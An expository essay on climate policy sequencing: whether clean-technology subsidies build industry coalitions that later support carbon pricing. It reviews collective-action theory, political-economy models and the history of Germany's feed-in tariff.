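# Clean-technology subsidies as a way to build support for later climate regulation

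## The case for subsidies before carbon prices

Policy sequencing means adopting policies in an order that makes later, stricter ones politically possible. In climate politics, the term usually means subsidising clean technology first and charging for emissions afterwards. The political scientists who defend this order expect subsidies to create industries that would benefit from stricter climate law and lobby for it. Many economists would instead start with a carbon price, because firms that face one make the cheapest emissions cuts first. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence, where progress in making systems safe might create companies that want safety rules.

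### The instruments

Carbon pricing means charging for emissions, through a tax or tradable allowances. Under a hypothetical tax of $50 a tonne, a coal plant that emits 3 million tonnes a year pays $150 million. An emissions trading system caps total emissions and divides the cap into allowances that firms can trade. If one firm can cut a tonne for $20 and another only for $80, the first makes the cut and sells its spare allowance to the second for $50, leaving each firm $30 better off. Governments can ratchet up either policy, making it stricter in steps, for example by lowering the cap faster.

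Green industrial policy is government support for making or deploying low-carbon technology. Its best-known form in electricity is the feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price per unit of renewable power, usually for 15 to 20 years. A household that feeds 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year into the grid receives $800 at a tariff of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but would receive $200 at a wholesale price of 5 cents. A renewable portfolio standard requires utilities to get a set share of the electricity they sell from renewable sources. If the share is 20 percent, a utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours must get 2 million of them from renewable sources.

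### Why a carbon price is hard to pass

Suppose a carbon tax costs one power company $150 million a year and prevents $300 million a year in climate damage. The benefit is twice the cost, but spread over 300 million people it comes to a dollar each per year. That is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist to support the tax, but the company will hire lobbyists to oppose it because it stands to lose $150 million a year.

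In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act for a shared interest unless their group is quite small, or unless coercion or some other special device makes them (recounted in Ostrom, *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*). Eichengreen (2021) applies this to a carbon tax in *Logic of Effective Climate Action*, arguing that virtually everyone on the planet would benefit, but that those who bear an outsized share of the cost will mobilise against it unless someone gives them a reason not to.

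Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) illustrate the problem with a small model. Two poor citizens face one wealthy citizen over a policy worth *B* to each of the poor, and lobbying costs each person *c*. A poor citizen who lobbies alone wins half the time and so expects *B*/2 − *c*. If both lobby, they win two thirds of the time and each expects 2*B*/3 − *c*. When *c* is between *B*/2 and 2*B*/3, both would gain by lobbying together, but neither lobbies. For example, if the policy is worth $12 and lobbying costs $7, a poor citizen expects to lose $1 by lobbying alone but gain $1 if both lobby. If one did start, the other would have even less reason to join, because paying $7 to lobby would raise their chance of winning only from one half to two thirds, which is worth $2 to him. The wealthy citizen has enough at stake to lobby regardless.

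In the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. As Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* presents the scheme, policies with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits, such as closing tax loopholes, produce "entrepreneurial politics", in which someone has to mobilise a public that would otherwise not take part. Policies with dispersed costs and concentrated benefits, such as spending on rivers and harbours, produce "client politics". Where costs and benefits are both concentrated, organised groups fight each other. A carbon price falls into the entrepreneurial category, while a feed-in tariff is client politics. In Wilson's terms, putting subsidies first is a plan to begin with client politics so that carbon regulation later has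 organised supporters as well as organised opponents.

Olson's logic doesn't explain all of the opposition, though. The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, a bill for a national carbon price, passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, finds in congressional documents that Republican and some Democratic senators worried about what higher energy prices would do to their constituents. Drivers and people with houses to heat aren't a small organised group, but they vote and notice fuel prices, and a new solar lobby would do little to reassure them.

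### How policies change politics

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on the politics of later policy. It is positive if the policy builds support and negative if it builds opposition. Campbell, in *Policy Makes Politics*, traces the study of policy feedback to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 work on the American tariff, in which he wrote that "new policies create a new politics".

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the ways in which policies affect later politics. A policy can give a group resources. In Sweden the unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union and helped build powerful labour confederations. A policy can also change what people have at stake. Each working generation of Americans pays for the pensions of the one before, so a switch to private accounts would make one generation pay for both its parents'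 pensions and its own. Pierson thinks this made any major privatisation impossible for Ronald Reagan. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind, and Margaret Thatcher moved its pensions a long way toward private provision. The American case is an example of lock-in, in which a policy becomes hard to replace because groups have come to depend on it. Finally, policies shape beliefs, because officials and voters draw lessons from how a programme went and then use the same tool again or avoid it.

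A subsidy can build a lobby for itself and also turn other people against later subsidies. Pierson uses the sociologist Theda Skocpol's example of pensions for veterans of the American Civil War. After Congress made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more and so became a constituency, meaning an organised group with a stake in a policy. Middle-class reformers saw the same programme as a scandal of patronage, and their distaste held back federal social spending for decades, until the New Deal.

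Regulation can also lead its opponents to organise. Pierson cites David Vogel's account of the American regulatory statutes of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once. Executives who had never thought they shared interests found that they did, and backed groups such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. An economy-wide carbon price would also apply to many industries at once.

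Pierson acknowledged that scholars had many persuasive examples but did not know how common the effects were or when to expect them. The same caution applies to climate policy, where most of the evidence also consists of individual cases.

### Carrots buy sticks

Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the climate version in a short article in *Science*, *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

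1. Carbon pricing starts with well-organised opponents and hardly any organised friends.
2. The government therefore begins with direct support for particular sectors, such as a feed-in tariff or a portfolio standard. Thin support spread across the whole economy would not do, because nobody would gain enough from it to organise.
3. Firms and investors respond by building things: wind farms, factories, installation businesses.
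4. They now have capital to protect, and there are few enough of them to organise.
5. They join the coalition for climate policy, and the government can pass a carbon price that it could not have passed before. The price then enlarges the clean industries, and with them the coalition.

Kelsey and co-authors accept that a carbon price is more efficient than subsidies. But in the university's press release, *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), Kelsey argues that less efficient but politically stronger tools may still lower the total cost in the long run if they speed up the whole process. That saving depends entirely on governments taking the later steps. A country that subsidizes clean technology but never follows with regulation pays more for its emission cuts than it would have under a carbon price.

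The article's main evidence, as reported by the environmental magazine Grist, is that nearly two thirds of the 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted a carbon price before 2013 already had a feed-in tariff or a portfolio standard. The other third or so adopted a carbon price without having either policy first. The overall pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because subsidies are easier to pass and so tend to come first everywhere, or because green-minded electorates get both policies sooner or later. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many jurisdictions subsidised renewables but never priced carbon, and the count includes only jurisdictions that adopted a carbon price.

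Meckling returned to the subject with the economists Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), which describes California and the European Union as having followed this kind of sequence. They are more open about its risks and name two. One is excess rent capture, where subsidised firms collect more than they need to build, as when a tariff stays at 20 cents after the cost of solar power has fallen to 8. The other is lock-in, which can also be a drawback because the lobby that was supposed to help bring about a carbon price may instead defend the subsidies it already has. *Step-by-Step*, a December 2024 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, adds that subsidies cost more as the industry grows, and that those for electric cars go mostly to richer buyers while taxpayers as a whole pay for them.

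Later writers sometimes state the conclusion more firmly. Driscoll, citing the 2017 article, writes that decarbonisation is most successful when carrots come before sticks. Yet in a more recent modelling study, *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues, including Meckling, write that "little is known" about how such sequencing affects future policies, emissions and costs. This more cautious view seems closer to the truth.

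### The green spiral

Kelsey had already worked out the mechanism in her doctoral dissertation, *The Green Spiral* (2014). In her account, a "green spiral" begins with a policy that is usually moderate or weak. Industries adapt by investing or by changing how they do business, and the investment changes their material interests. For example, a company that has built a factory for a substitute chemical wants rules that secure a market for it. The company lobbies for such rules, which widens the range of policies that can pass. The next round of policy is stronger and leads to more investment.

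Kelsey's strongest example is the protection of the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 put moderate limits on CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Some leading producers invested in substitutes, which shifted the national positions of the United States and Britain enough to allow tighter limits in 1990. Nearly all the major producers then invested, and the parties tightened the limits again in 1992. France, whose industry moved later, was slower to change its position. In the climate talks, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was too weak to start a similar process in the United States or China. Kelsey found that green industry grew at the margins in both countries, but fossil fuels grew too, and national positions hardly changed.

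The ozone spiral, however, started with a mild regulation rather than a subsidy. In Kelsey's account, the important step is getting firms to make investments they can't easily reverse, and a weak rule can do that as well as a subsidy can. By the same reasoning, some popular first steps are poor ones. Kelsey argues that efficiency programmes and low carbon prices lead firms to make the cheapest cuts, usually small adjustments to existing equipment, so the next round of cuts costs more and has no new supporters. *“Big Push” Green Industrial Policy* (Jaakkola, van der Ploeg and Venables, 2023) makes the related point that long-lived green investments depend on the taxes investors expect rather than on today's, so a carbon tax that everyone expects the next government to repeal will not lead to many new wind farms.

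Ozone was also the easier problem because the CFC producers could make the substitutes themselves, using related chemistry. Kelsey concedes that coal and oil companies have no such obvious new business to move into, so in climate policy the new constituency has to outweigh the old one instead of absorbing it. Noema's *It’s Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* argues that owners of green assets cannot yet match the political power of owners of fossil ones. If that is right, subsidies alone will not be enough, and governments must also weaken the incumbents directly.

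### Cheaper technology and stronger lobbies

Subsidies can make later regulation easier to adopt in two ways, which most accounts of sequencing mention together. Through the interest-group effect, described above, subsidies create or enlarge groups that lobby for later regulation. Through the cost effect, subsidies make clean technology cheaper, so later regulation costs less and meets less resistance even if no group lobbies for it.

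A rough calculation shows how much the cost effect could do. Suppose coal power costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour and emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide for each, while solar power costs 20 cents. Replacing coal with solar then costs 14 cents per kilogram of carbon dioxide avoided, or $140 a tonne. Under a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, the utility keeps burning coal and power costs 5 cents more. If solar falls to 8 cents, replacing coal costs $20 a tonne, so the same tax makes the utility switch and power costs only 2 cents more than it did before the tax. Cheaper solar therefore cuts the price increase by more than half, which weakens the case against the tax even in a country with no solar companies.

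Cheap panels also lower the cost of regulation wherever anyone can import them, while a manufacturer lobbies mainly where it has factories and workers. A clean-energy lobby can counter the coal lobby in legislative committees, while lower costs address the concerns of voters with heating bills, who worried the senators in 2009. Kelsey offers one piece of evidence that technology isn't enough by itself. Substitutes for CFCs existed well before the Montreal Protocol, but interests shifted only when firms started to invest. Those substitutes were expensive, however, so the case is weak evidence of what cheap ones would have done.

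### Defending a subsidy, defending a law, winning a stricter one

If subsidies create a clean industry, that industry may play any of three political roles. People who cite the argument often treat these roles as one.

A group that receives a subsidy may defend it. Civil War veterans did, and so did Ford and General Motors, which Noema reports lobbied to keep tax credits that supported their battery production. *Does Green Growth Foster Green Policies?*, which uses data on wind and solar manufacturing from 2010 to 2018, argues that such industries make a country's renewable energy policy more ambitious. Olson would have predicted this support, since the policies benefit the industry directly. But the support does not always protect the policies. *Quest for Durability* describes the history of renewable energy as full of ambitious policies that governments later revised or suddenly cut.

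The industry may go further and defend an existing climate law whose main burden falls on others, as in the defeat of Proposition 23, a ballot measure against California's climate law. This is better evidence because the firms are fighting for regulation. But a coalition that can block a repeal may still be too weak to pass a bill, which is usually harder.

The subsidised industry may also win a stricter law. Only this outcome would fully confirm the argument, which promised that subsidies would lead to regulation and not just to more subsidies. Even a carbon price may not be strict enough. According to the 2015 article itself, in a passage that Grist quotes, carbon pricing schemes tend to accommodate polluters and end up only marginally effective. In a convincing case, subsidised firms would have pressed for a strict rule, and legislators would have passed it partly because of that pressure,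 not merely because the technology had become cheap.

Firms that lobby for subsidies may not go on to lobby for carbon prices without some push. A household on a 20-cent feed-in tariff receives 20 cents whatever coal power costs, so a carbon tax adds nothing to its income. Owning panels gives it a reason to defend the tariff but not to care about the tax. A developer who must sell the next wind farm's output at market prices has a reason to care about the tax, as does the company that makes the turbines.

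## Models of how one policy makes the next one possible

A government can announce subsidies now and a carbon price in ten years, but the next government can cancel the carbon price. Besley and Persson's *The Political Economics of Green Transitions* models this problem by assuming that democratic governments cannot commit to future policy. For the plan to work, the subsidies have to change something the next government will inherit, such as the price of solar panels, the number of wind farms or the interests of legislators. Models of sequencing differ mainly in which of these changes matters.

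### Four barriers

In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues begin by sorting the obstacles that keep climate policy weak into four kinds. The group includes all four people who wrote the "winning coalitions" article, as well as several economists.

Cost is a barrier because deeper emission cuts require more expensive measures, and a coalition that accepted a cheap policy may break up over a costly one. Distribution is a barrier because, as Olson argued, a few organised losers can defeat many scattered winners. Institutions are a barrier when an agency lacks expertise or the law gives opponents a veto. For example, EU-level taxes need the consent of every member state, which helped push the EU toward emissions trading. The last barrier is free riding. Other countries benefit from one country's emission cuts without paying for them, and factories may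 move to places with weaker rules.

The tightest barrier sets how strict a policy can be. Suppose voters would accept a carbon price of up to $60 a tonne, industrial lobbies would block anything above $20, the environment agency could administer a price of up to $50, and factories would start to leave at $40. The highest feasible price is $20. If subsidies create a clean-energy lobby strong enough to raise the lobbies' limit to $70, the feasible price rises to $40, the point at which factories would start to leave. Cheaper solar panels would not have raised the feasible price at the start, because voters' tolerance for costs was not the tightest barrier. So whether the cost effect or the interest-group effect matters more may depend on which barrier is tightest in a given country at the time.

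Real barriers interact more than this example suggests. A carbon price is a cheap way to cut emissions, but it visibly raises energy prices, which can drive factories abroad or turn voters against the whole programme. Pahle and colleagues count a strategy as successful if it lowers at least one barrier without raising the others, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a country's other barriers have risen.

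They also set out what a researcher must show before claiming that one policy led to another:

1. A barrier existed.
2. The earlier policy helped to overcome it, in a way that the researcher can explain exactly.
3. A stricter policy followed as a consequence.

This rules out arguments that rely only on the order of events. For instance, the finding that most jurisdictions with a carbon price already had a feed-in tariff or portfolio standard does not by itself meet any of the three conditions. But nobody needs to have planned the sequence. A subsidy adopted to please farmers would count if it later made a carbon price possible.

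Pahle and colleagues concede that such causal links are very difficult to prove rigorously. The journal version of their paper, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), still only "postulates" the barriers and illustrates them with examples from Germany and California. The framework can help check whether a case supports sequencing, but it isn't evidence that sequencing works.

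### Governments that expect to lose office

Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, assumes that present politics rule out an immediate solution to global warming. Policymakers therefore take small steps first and aim for a comprehensive climate regime later. On this view, they should choose early steps that build technology and political support. Urpelainen calls this strategy "dream big, win small" and applies it to technology agreements and to climate finance from rich countries to poor ones.

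The next government may not favour renewable energy. *Political Competition, Path Dependence, and the Strategy of Sustainable Energy Transitions* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2013) therefore models competition between a "green" government, which favours it, and a "brown" one, which does not. The government in office decides how much to support renewables, and its support changes the size of the clean-energy lobby that the next government has to deal with.

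Suppose a brown government would cut renewable support to zero if the industry were tiny, but only by half if it employed 50,000 people. A green government that was certain to stay in office would gain little from creating those jobs, because it could set the level of support every year. One that expects to lose the next election has a strong reason to create them while it can. Aklin and Urpelainen find that green governments can lock in their policies in this way. Brown governments hold support below the level they would otherwise choose, to avoid creating a lobby that will demand more. The lobby's effect is smaller when international energy prices are high, presumably because even a brown government then wants alternatives to imported fuel.

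A government can reason this way even if clean firms do not lobby. In *Sticks vs Carrots* (Behmer, 2023), the green party subsidises clean power because a wind farm costs a lot to build but almost nothing to run, so it keeps generating under any later government. Suppose the green party values the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $100 and the brown party at $20, and each sets the carbon tax at that value when in office. Coal power costs $40 a megawatt-hour before tax and emits one tonne, so electricity sells for $140 under the green party and $60 under the brown one. An investor who thinks each party is equally likely to govern in future expects an average price of $100. But the green party values each megawatt-hour of wind power at $140 whoever governs, because the coal power it replaces would do the same damage under either party. Investors will therefore build fewer wind farms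 than the green party wants, and a subsidy can make up the difference. If the green party were certain to govern forever, a carbon tax would be enough.

Behmer estimates that the green party's best subsidy is between 5 and 17 percent of the cost of investment. If the party used only a carbon tax, clean investment would be 34 percent lower. These figures come from a model in which power plants never wear out. Real plants last 25 to 50 years, so a wind farm would constrain later governments for less time than in the model.

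Behmer's brown party behaves differently from Aklin and Urpelainen's. In some versions of Behmer's model, it also subsidises clean investment, at about 60 percent of the green party's rate, because investors would otherwise wait for the next green government's higher subsidies. The models differ because Behmer fixes each party's chance of winning in advance and leaves out lobbying, so wind farm owners can't lobby against the brown party or make it less likely to win.

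Dumas and colleagues find another reason for a brown party to invest in *Political competition and renewable energy transitions over long time horizons* (2016). They simulate 50 years of elections in which renewables become cheaper as countries build more of them. If the green party is zealous enough to launch a very expensive crash programme, a less committed brown party builds some renewables while in office to make that programme less likely, and this investment lowers costs further. The compromise depends on the brown party caring less about energy than its rival. Dumas and colleagues think the prospects are much worse in the United States, where opponents of renewables are also strongly committed.

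### Buying a majority

None of these models shows how a legislature full of polluting districts comes to vote for a carbon tax. Dodyk (2024), in *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition*, models that vote directly. Each district has either clean or polluting capital, and its legislator cares only about the district's income. Polluting districts can switch to clean capital at a fixed cost, but clean technology is more productive in some districts than in others. The game lasts two periods, each with the same order of moves:

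1. Chance selects a green or brown proposer, with the current one more or less likely to stay depending on the risk of turnover.
2. The proposer offers a package made up of a carbon tax, a subsidy for switching to clean capital and an equal payment to (or tax on) every district.
3. The package passes if a majority prefers it to existing policy.
4. Districts decide how much to produce and whether to switch.

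If 70 of 100 districts pollute, a green proposer has to win over at least 21 of them for a majority. It starts with a low carbon tax, or none, and a subsidy just large enough to win the last vote it needs. Districts where clean technology works better than in that last district gain from the deal and switch. By the second period most districts are clean, and a green proposer can pass a carbon tax equal to the full damage from emissions. Clean districts vote for the tax because they share the revenue without paying it. If a brown proposer has taken over by then, the new majority at least keeps the existing tax in place.

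The districts that were clean from the start limit what the proposer can offer. They help pay for the subsidy, so they accept it only if current and future carbon tax revenue will cover the cost. The plan fails if clean technology is too unproductive or switching is too expensive. It also fails if the green party values the damage from emissions too highly. Polluting producers then expect such heavy losses from not switching that the cost of the subsidy rises above what the clean districts will accept.

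According to Dodyk, a higher risk of losing office can also help a green government begin the sequence by lowering the cost of the subsidy, an effect separate from tying a successor's hands. Fewer producers take the subsidy if they doubt that a high carbon tax will follow. That leaves more money to hand out to districts, which can be enough to win the vote when most districts pollute. But the brown party is then more likely to take over and stop the sequence halfway.

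Expectations of a carbon price can also be self-fulfilling. If enough producers believe one is coming, they invest in clean capital and lose their reason to oppose it. Dodyk concludes that even a non-binding net-zero target can have real effects if the government is sufficiently committed and the initial opposition isn't too strong.

This model isolates the interest-group effect from almost everything else. It assumes that the government returns carbon revenue equally to all districts, which gives every clean district a direct financial reason to support the tax. The household on a fixed tariff in the previous section would have such a reason only if it also received a share of the revenue.

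### Voters who lose their jobs

Voters can end a policy even when industry accepts it. Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt (2024) study this in *Feasible Climate Policies in a Democracy with a Climate-Denying Party* using an agent-based model, a simulation in which many firms follow simple rules and together produce the economy's overall behaviour. The model has 50 machinery makers, 200 consumer-goods makers and one electricity company. Every four years an election decides between a green party that imposes an ambitious climate policy and a brown party that scraps it. Voters judge the governing party on unemployment and global warming.

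If the green party always rules, a high carbon tax holds warming to 1.8 degrees. It also raises energy prices so sharply that machinery makers cut production, and unemployment reaches 17.6 percent in 2024–2028, compared with 4.4 percent without the policy. If a coin toss decides each election, warming reaches 3 degrees, because the electricity company builds fossil plants whenever the brown party is in office. If voters respond to unemployment, the green party loses most elections and warming reaches 3.5 degrees by 2100.

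What the government does with the tax revenue matters a great deal. Using it to subsidise wages brings unemployment back close to normal, and voters stop punishing the green party, although warming still reaches about 3 degrees. Using it to subsidise clean power plants speeds up the transition but leaves unemployment peaking at about 20 percent, so the policy is no safer at the next election. The most successful package has three parts:

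- a carbon tax on machinery makers that pushes them to switch to electricity,
- a ban on new fossil power plants, announced 16 years in advance,
- a modest general carbon tax that pays for clean plants.

During the 16 years the electricity company invests in clean technology, which makes it cheaper by the time the ban begins.

Unlike the others, this mechanism doesn't require any industry to change sides. The green party survives by choosing policies that eliminate fewer jobs. But the simulation doesn't test a full sequence, since the green party introduces its whole package at once. Di Benedetto and colleagues also let each party reverse the other's policies instantly, which leaves out the clean-energy lobby that Aklin and Urpelainen expect to defend green policies. The simulation is better read as a test of which opening policy could survive an election.

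### An illustration with numbers

A simple sum with made-up numbers can show how the two effects combine. Let *K* be the political weight of clean industry and *V* the public's acceptance of a carbon price. The carbon price passes if *K* + *V*, minus any support lost to higher electricity bills, is at least 10, the weight of the opposition.

| Situation | *K* | *V* | Lost to higher bills | Total | Does it pass? |
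|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before subsidies | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | No |
| After subsidies | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Factories move abroad | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Technology costs do not fall | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Subsidies raise electricity bills | 5 | 7 | 3 | 9 | No |

The rise in *K* is the interest-group effect and the rise in *V* is the cost effect. In this example, the carbon price passes only with both effects. If the opposition weighed only 9, either effect would be enough, and an observer could not tell from the price's passage which one was responsible.

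Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, offer a more general version. Their politician chooses the level of climate ambition that maximises

*W* = *α*[*βG*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *β*)*F*<sub>c</sub>] + (1 − *α*)[*φG*<sub>b</sub> + (1 − *φ*)*F*<sub>b</sub>]

Here *G* is the welfare that supporters expect from climate policy, *F* is the welfare that opponents expect from it, and the subscripts mark citizens (c) and businesses (b). The weight *α* is the influence of citizens relative to businesses, while *β* and *φ* are the supporters' shares of influence within each group. Suppose citizens and businesses count equally, and supporters hold 60 percent of the influence among citizens but only 10 percent among businesses, which gives them 35 percent overall. For supporters to reach half without changing any citizen's mind, clean firms would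 have to raise their share of business influence from 10 to 40 percent. That would be a large shift in the United States, where Srivastav and Rafaty cite estimates that opponents of climate policy spent over $2 billion on lobbying Congress between 2000 and 2016, roughly ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies.

The table also assumes that clean firms use their influence to support the carbon price, but they might oppose one that would replace their subsidies. If the 3 points of influence that subsidies added to *K* counted against the carbon price, the total would be 2 − 3 + 7 = 6, the same as before the subsidies began.

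### Subsidies that are hard to end

Many economists worry that a government that starts with an expensive policy may never move on to a cheaper one. Pahle and colleagues call this "bad lock-in" and mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy coalition has resisted stricter carbon pricing that would replace the support it receives.

Subsidies that become locked in can be costly in several ways. They make energy cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. They reward a wind farm equally whether it replaces coal or less polluting gas. Governments must also raise other taxes to pay for them, whereas a carbon tax brings in revenue. Behmer cites a 2017 poll of expert economists in which 60 percent judged carbon taxes the more efficient policy and 18 percent chose subsidies.

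Getting stuck also makes the later steps harder. In Luo and colleagues' model of the American energy system, a subsidies-first strategy still needs a later carbon price of similar size. According to Peng's *What About Emissions?*, if the country aims for 80 percent decarbonisation by 2050 and relies on subsidies for up to ten years before it introduces a carbon price, the price needed in 2050 is 11 percent higher than if it had used a carbon price from the start. After twenty years of subsidies, it is as much as 40 percent higher. A delay meant to win political support could thus make a carbon price harder for the next government to pass.

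Governments can design the subsidy to limit the risk. A sunset clause ends it on a set date, or when the technology matures, unless lawmakers renew it. In an auction, the government announces how much clean power it wants and developers bid the price at which they would supply it. Competition pushes bids down as solar power gets cheaper, so new projects don't collect an outdated price, as they can under a fixed tariff. An auction also caps how much power the government subsidizes. Germany moved from fixed tariffs toward auctions after the cost of the tariffs surged.

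Defenders of sequencing can add that carbon pricing also risks lock-in. A modest carbon price makes gas more attractive than coal, and the companies that then build gas plants and pipelines may oppose deeper cuts. The inefficiency of starting with other policies may also be small. Pahle and colleagues cite modelling by Lawrence Goulder and co-authors in which a clean energy standard costs less than emissions trading at moderate levels of ambition, because it interferes less with existing taxes. Some economists now accept the sequence, including Schnitzer and Wagner (2024). In *The Best Climate Policy Puts Carrots Before Sticks*, they still regard a price on emissions as the only way to cut them rapidly at scale, but argue that the benefits of climate policy should come before the costs.

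An auction lowers the cost of a subsidy but gives firms no reason to prefer a carbon tax to another auction. A sunset clause might give them one, because they would have to sell at market prices once the subsidy ended. But these firms could instead lobby to extend the subsidy, and they may well succeed if they have enough influence to help pass a carbon price.

Ending support too abruptly also does harm. In Peng's account, steady subsidies cut American energy emissions by 32 percent between 2015 and 2030, but stop-start subsidies cut them by only 24 percent. A carbon price introduced late, after stop-start subsidies, has to be 67 percent higher in 2050 than one imposed from the start. Investors would need to know the date of a sunset clause well in advance and believe that lawmakers will not change it.

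## Germany's feed-in tariff and the renewable energy lobby

Germany adopted a feed-in tariff in 1990 and a national carbon price in 2019, which is the order that advocates of policy sequencing recommend. In between, it developed a large renewable energy industry with several lobbying associations. There is good evidence that this industry protected its feed-in payments, but its role in the adoption of the carbon price is much harder to establish.

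### A law for small hydropower

In the 1980s a few large utilities dominated German electricity. They relied on coal and nuclear power and saw small generators as uneconomic. The economics ministry, their main ally in government, refused to subsidise technologies that could not yet compete. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, opposition to nuclear power rose from about half the public to more than 70 percent within two years. A parliamentary commission on climate change then proposed a feed-in law, among other measures. According to *Three decades of renewable electricity policy in Germany* (2022), members of all parties increasingly agreed that it was time to create markets for renewable energy.

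*The politics and policy of energy system transformation* (Jacobsson and Lauber, 2006) gives the fullest account of how Germany's feed-in law passed. Several associations proposed the law, including one that represented about 3,500 owners of small hydropower plants. Many of these owners were conservatives, who could campaign for it inside a larger association of small and medium-sized firms. Lawmakers expected the law to support a few hundred megawatts of hydropower, and all parties voted for it. The big utilities opposed it, but they were busy taking over East Germany's electricity sector.

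The law required utilities to connect renewable generators to the grid and buy their power. Utilities paid 90 percent of the average retail price for wind and solar power, or about 17 pfennigs (8.7 euro cents) a kilowatt-hour. The local utility and its customers bore the cost, so regions with more wind turbines paid more.

Generators did not have to negotiate a contract, bid in an auction or obtain complicated permits, which suited farmers and citizens' groups. A separate federal programme paid wind power about 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour, and private operators such as farmers could also get an investment grant. Utilities that built their own wind turbines received nothing under the law, so most of the gains went to new owners and the companies that made their turbines. Wind capacity rose from about 20 megawatts in 1989 to nearly 490 in 1995, and the turbine makers brought local component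 suppliers into the industry. The hydropower owners who had campaigned for the law now had far more allies.

### The vote of 1997

Once wind power began to spread, the utilities challenged the law in court and lost. Their association then complained to the European Commission in 1996 that the tariff broke state aid rules. The economics ministry proposed lower rates, with the support of the Commission's competition department. The market for wind turbines stagnated while investors waited for the outcome.

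In 1997 metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmental, solar and wind associations in a large demonstration against the proposed cut to the feed-in tariff. The VDMA, the association of machinery makers, held a press conference in support. A wind turbine executive who belonged to the conservative CDU told an interviewer: "In this matter we collaborate with both the Greens and the Communists." The government lost the committee vote eight to seven, and as many as 20 members of the governing conservative parties seem to have been ready to vote against the cut in the full chamber.

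The vote was so close that almost any part of the coalition could have made the difference, including the churches, which had no money at stake. Public opinion also helped. In a 1993 survey of 24 countries that Jacobsson and Lauber cite, concern about global warming was greatest in Germany. But the wind industry could offer conservative members an argument about jobs, which environmental groups alone could not have offered in 1990, when there was hardly any wind industry.

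Solar power did worse than wind in the same years, under the same government and with the same public. A federal programme had put panels on more than 2,200 roofs by 1993, but that market was too small to justify new factories. The solar associations asked for a programme of 100,000 roofs, and the governing parties refused. Activists instead persuaded several dozen cities, beginning with Aachen, to have solar owners paid the full cost of their power. ASE, one of the two remaining cell makers, threatened to move abroad, and built a new factory in Germany only after it was promised federal support. This contrast is some evidence for the interest-group effect, since the technology with the larger industry kept its payments. But solar power also cost several times as much as wind, which may explain part of the difference.

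### The Act of 2000 and the change of ministry

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. The economics minister favoured a quota system, similar to a renewable portfolio standard. Members of parliament from the two parties instead wrote their own bill, which became the Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG, its German initials) in March 2000.

The Act separated the tariff from the retail price of electricity. Retail prices had fallen after Germany opened its electricity market to competition in 1998, and payments to wind farms had fallen with them. Under the Act, new wind turbines received 9.1 cents a kilowatt-hour for at least five years and 6.2 cents after that, while solar power received 50.6 cents. A rooftop solar system that fed 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year into the grid earned about €1,520, compared with about €260 at the original rate of the 1990 law. The Act guaranteed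 payment for 20 years and spread the cost evenly across the country. The rate for new solar installations fell by about 5 percent each year.

By this time the coalition behind the tariff included the VDMA, with about 3,000 member firms and a million employees, and IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) strongly opposed the bill. The utilities were no longer united. One large utility, PreussenElektra, spoke in favour of sharing the cost nationally, presumably because it had paid more than its share under the old law. The Social Democrats supported the bill because they feared that a shrinking home market would hurt German turbine makers, which had become the second largest wind industry in the world.

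The economics ministry had tried to cut the tariff in 1997, dilute the bill in 1999 and slow a new solar loan programme with red tape. After the 2002 election, in which the Greens gained votes and the Social Democrats lost them, the Greens had responsibility for renewable energy moved to the environment ministry, which they ran. In parliament, responsibility moved to the environment committee. This lowered an institutional barrier, one of Pahle and colleagues' four, because the economics ministry, the one closest to the utilities, could no longer draft or delay the law.

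"Veto" is too strong a word for what the economics ministry lost, however, because members of parliament had already overruled it twice. The ministry also kept some influence. In 2003, after economics minister Wolfgang Clement joined the critics of the Act, lawmakers added a hardship clause for firms that could prove the tariff seriously damaged their competitiveness. By 2026 the economics ministry was again in charge of the law and was trying to end the tariff for small solar owners.

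### The surcharge

Electricity customers paid for the EEG through a surcharge on their bills. Suppose grid operators pay renewable generators €20 billion in a year and resell the power for €5 billion. Customers cover the remaining €15 billion, which comes to a surcharge of €30 per megawatt-hour if they use 500 million megawatt-hours. If the government exempts a quarter of that consumption, the surcharge on the rest rises to €40 per megawatt-hour.

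The cost was modest at first. In 2002 generators received €2.2 billion, about half of what Germany had spent each year on supporting coal-fired electricity in the early 1990s. The Act capped the total solar capacity that could claim the tariff at 350 megawatts, which lawmakers raised to 1,000 in 2002, but it did not limit how much new capacity investors could add each year. Each installation also kept its rate for 20 years, so the owner of panels installed in 2000 still received 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2015, even though new panels had become cheaper.

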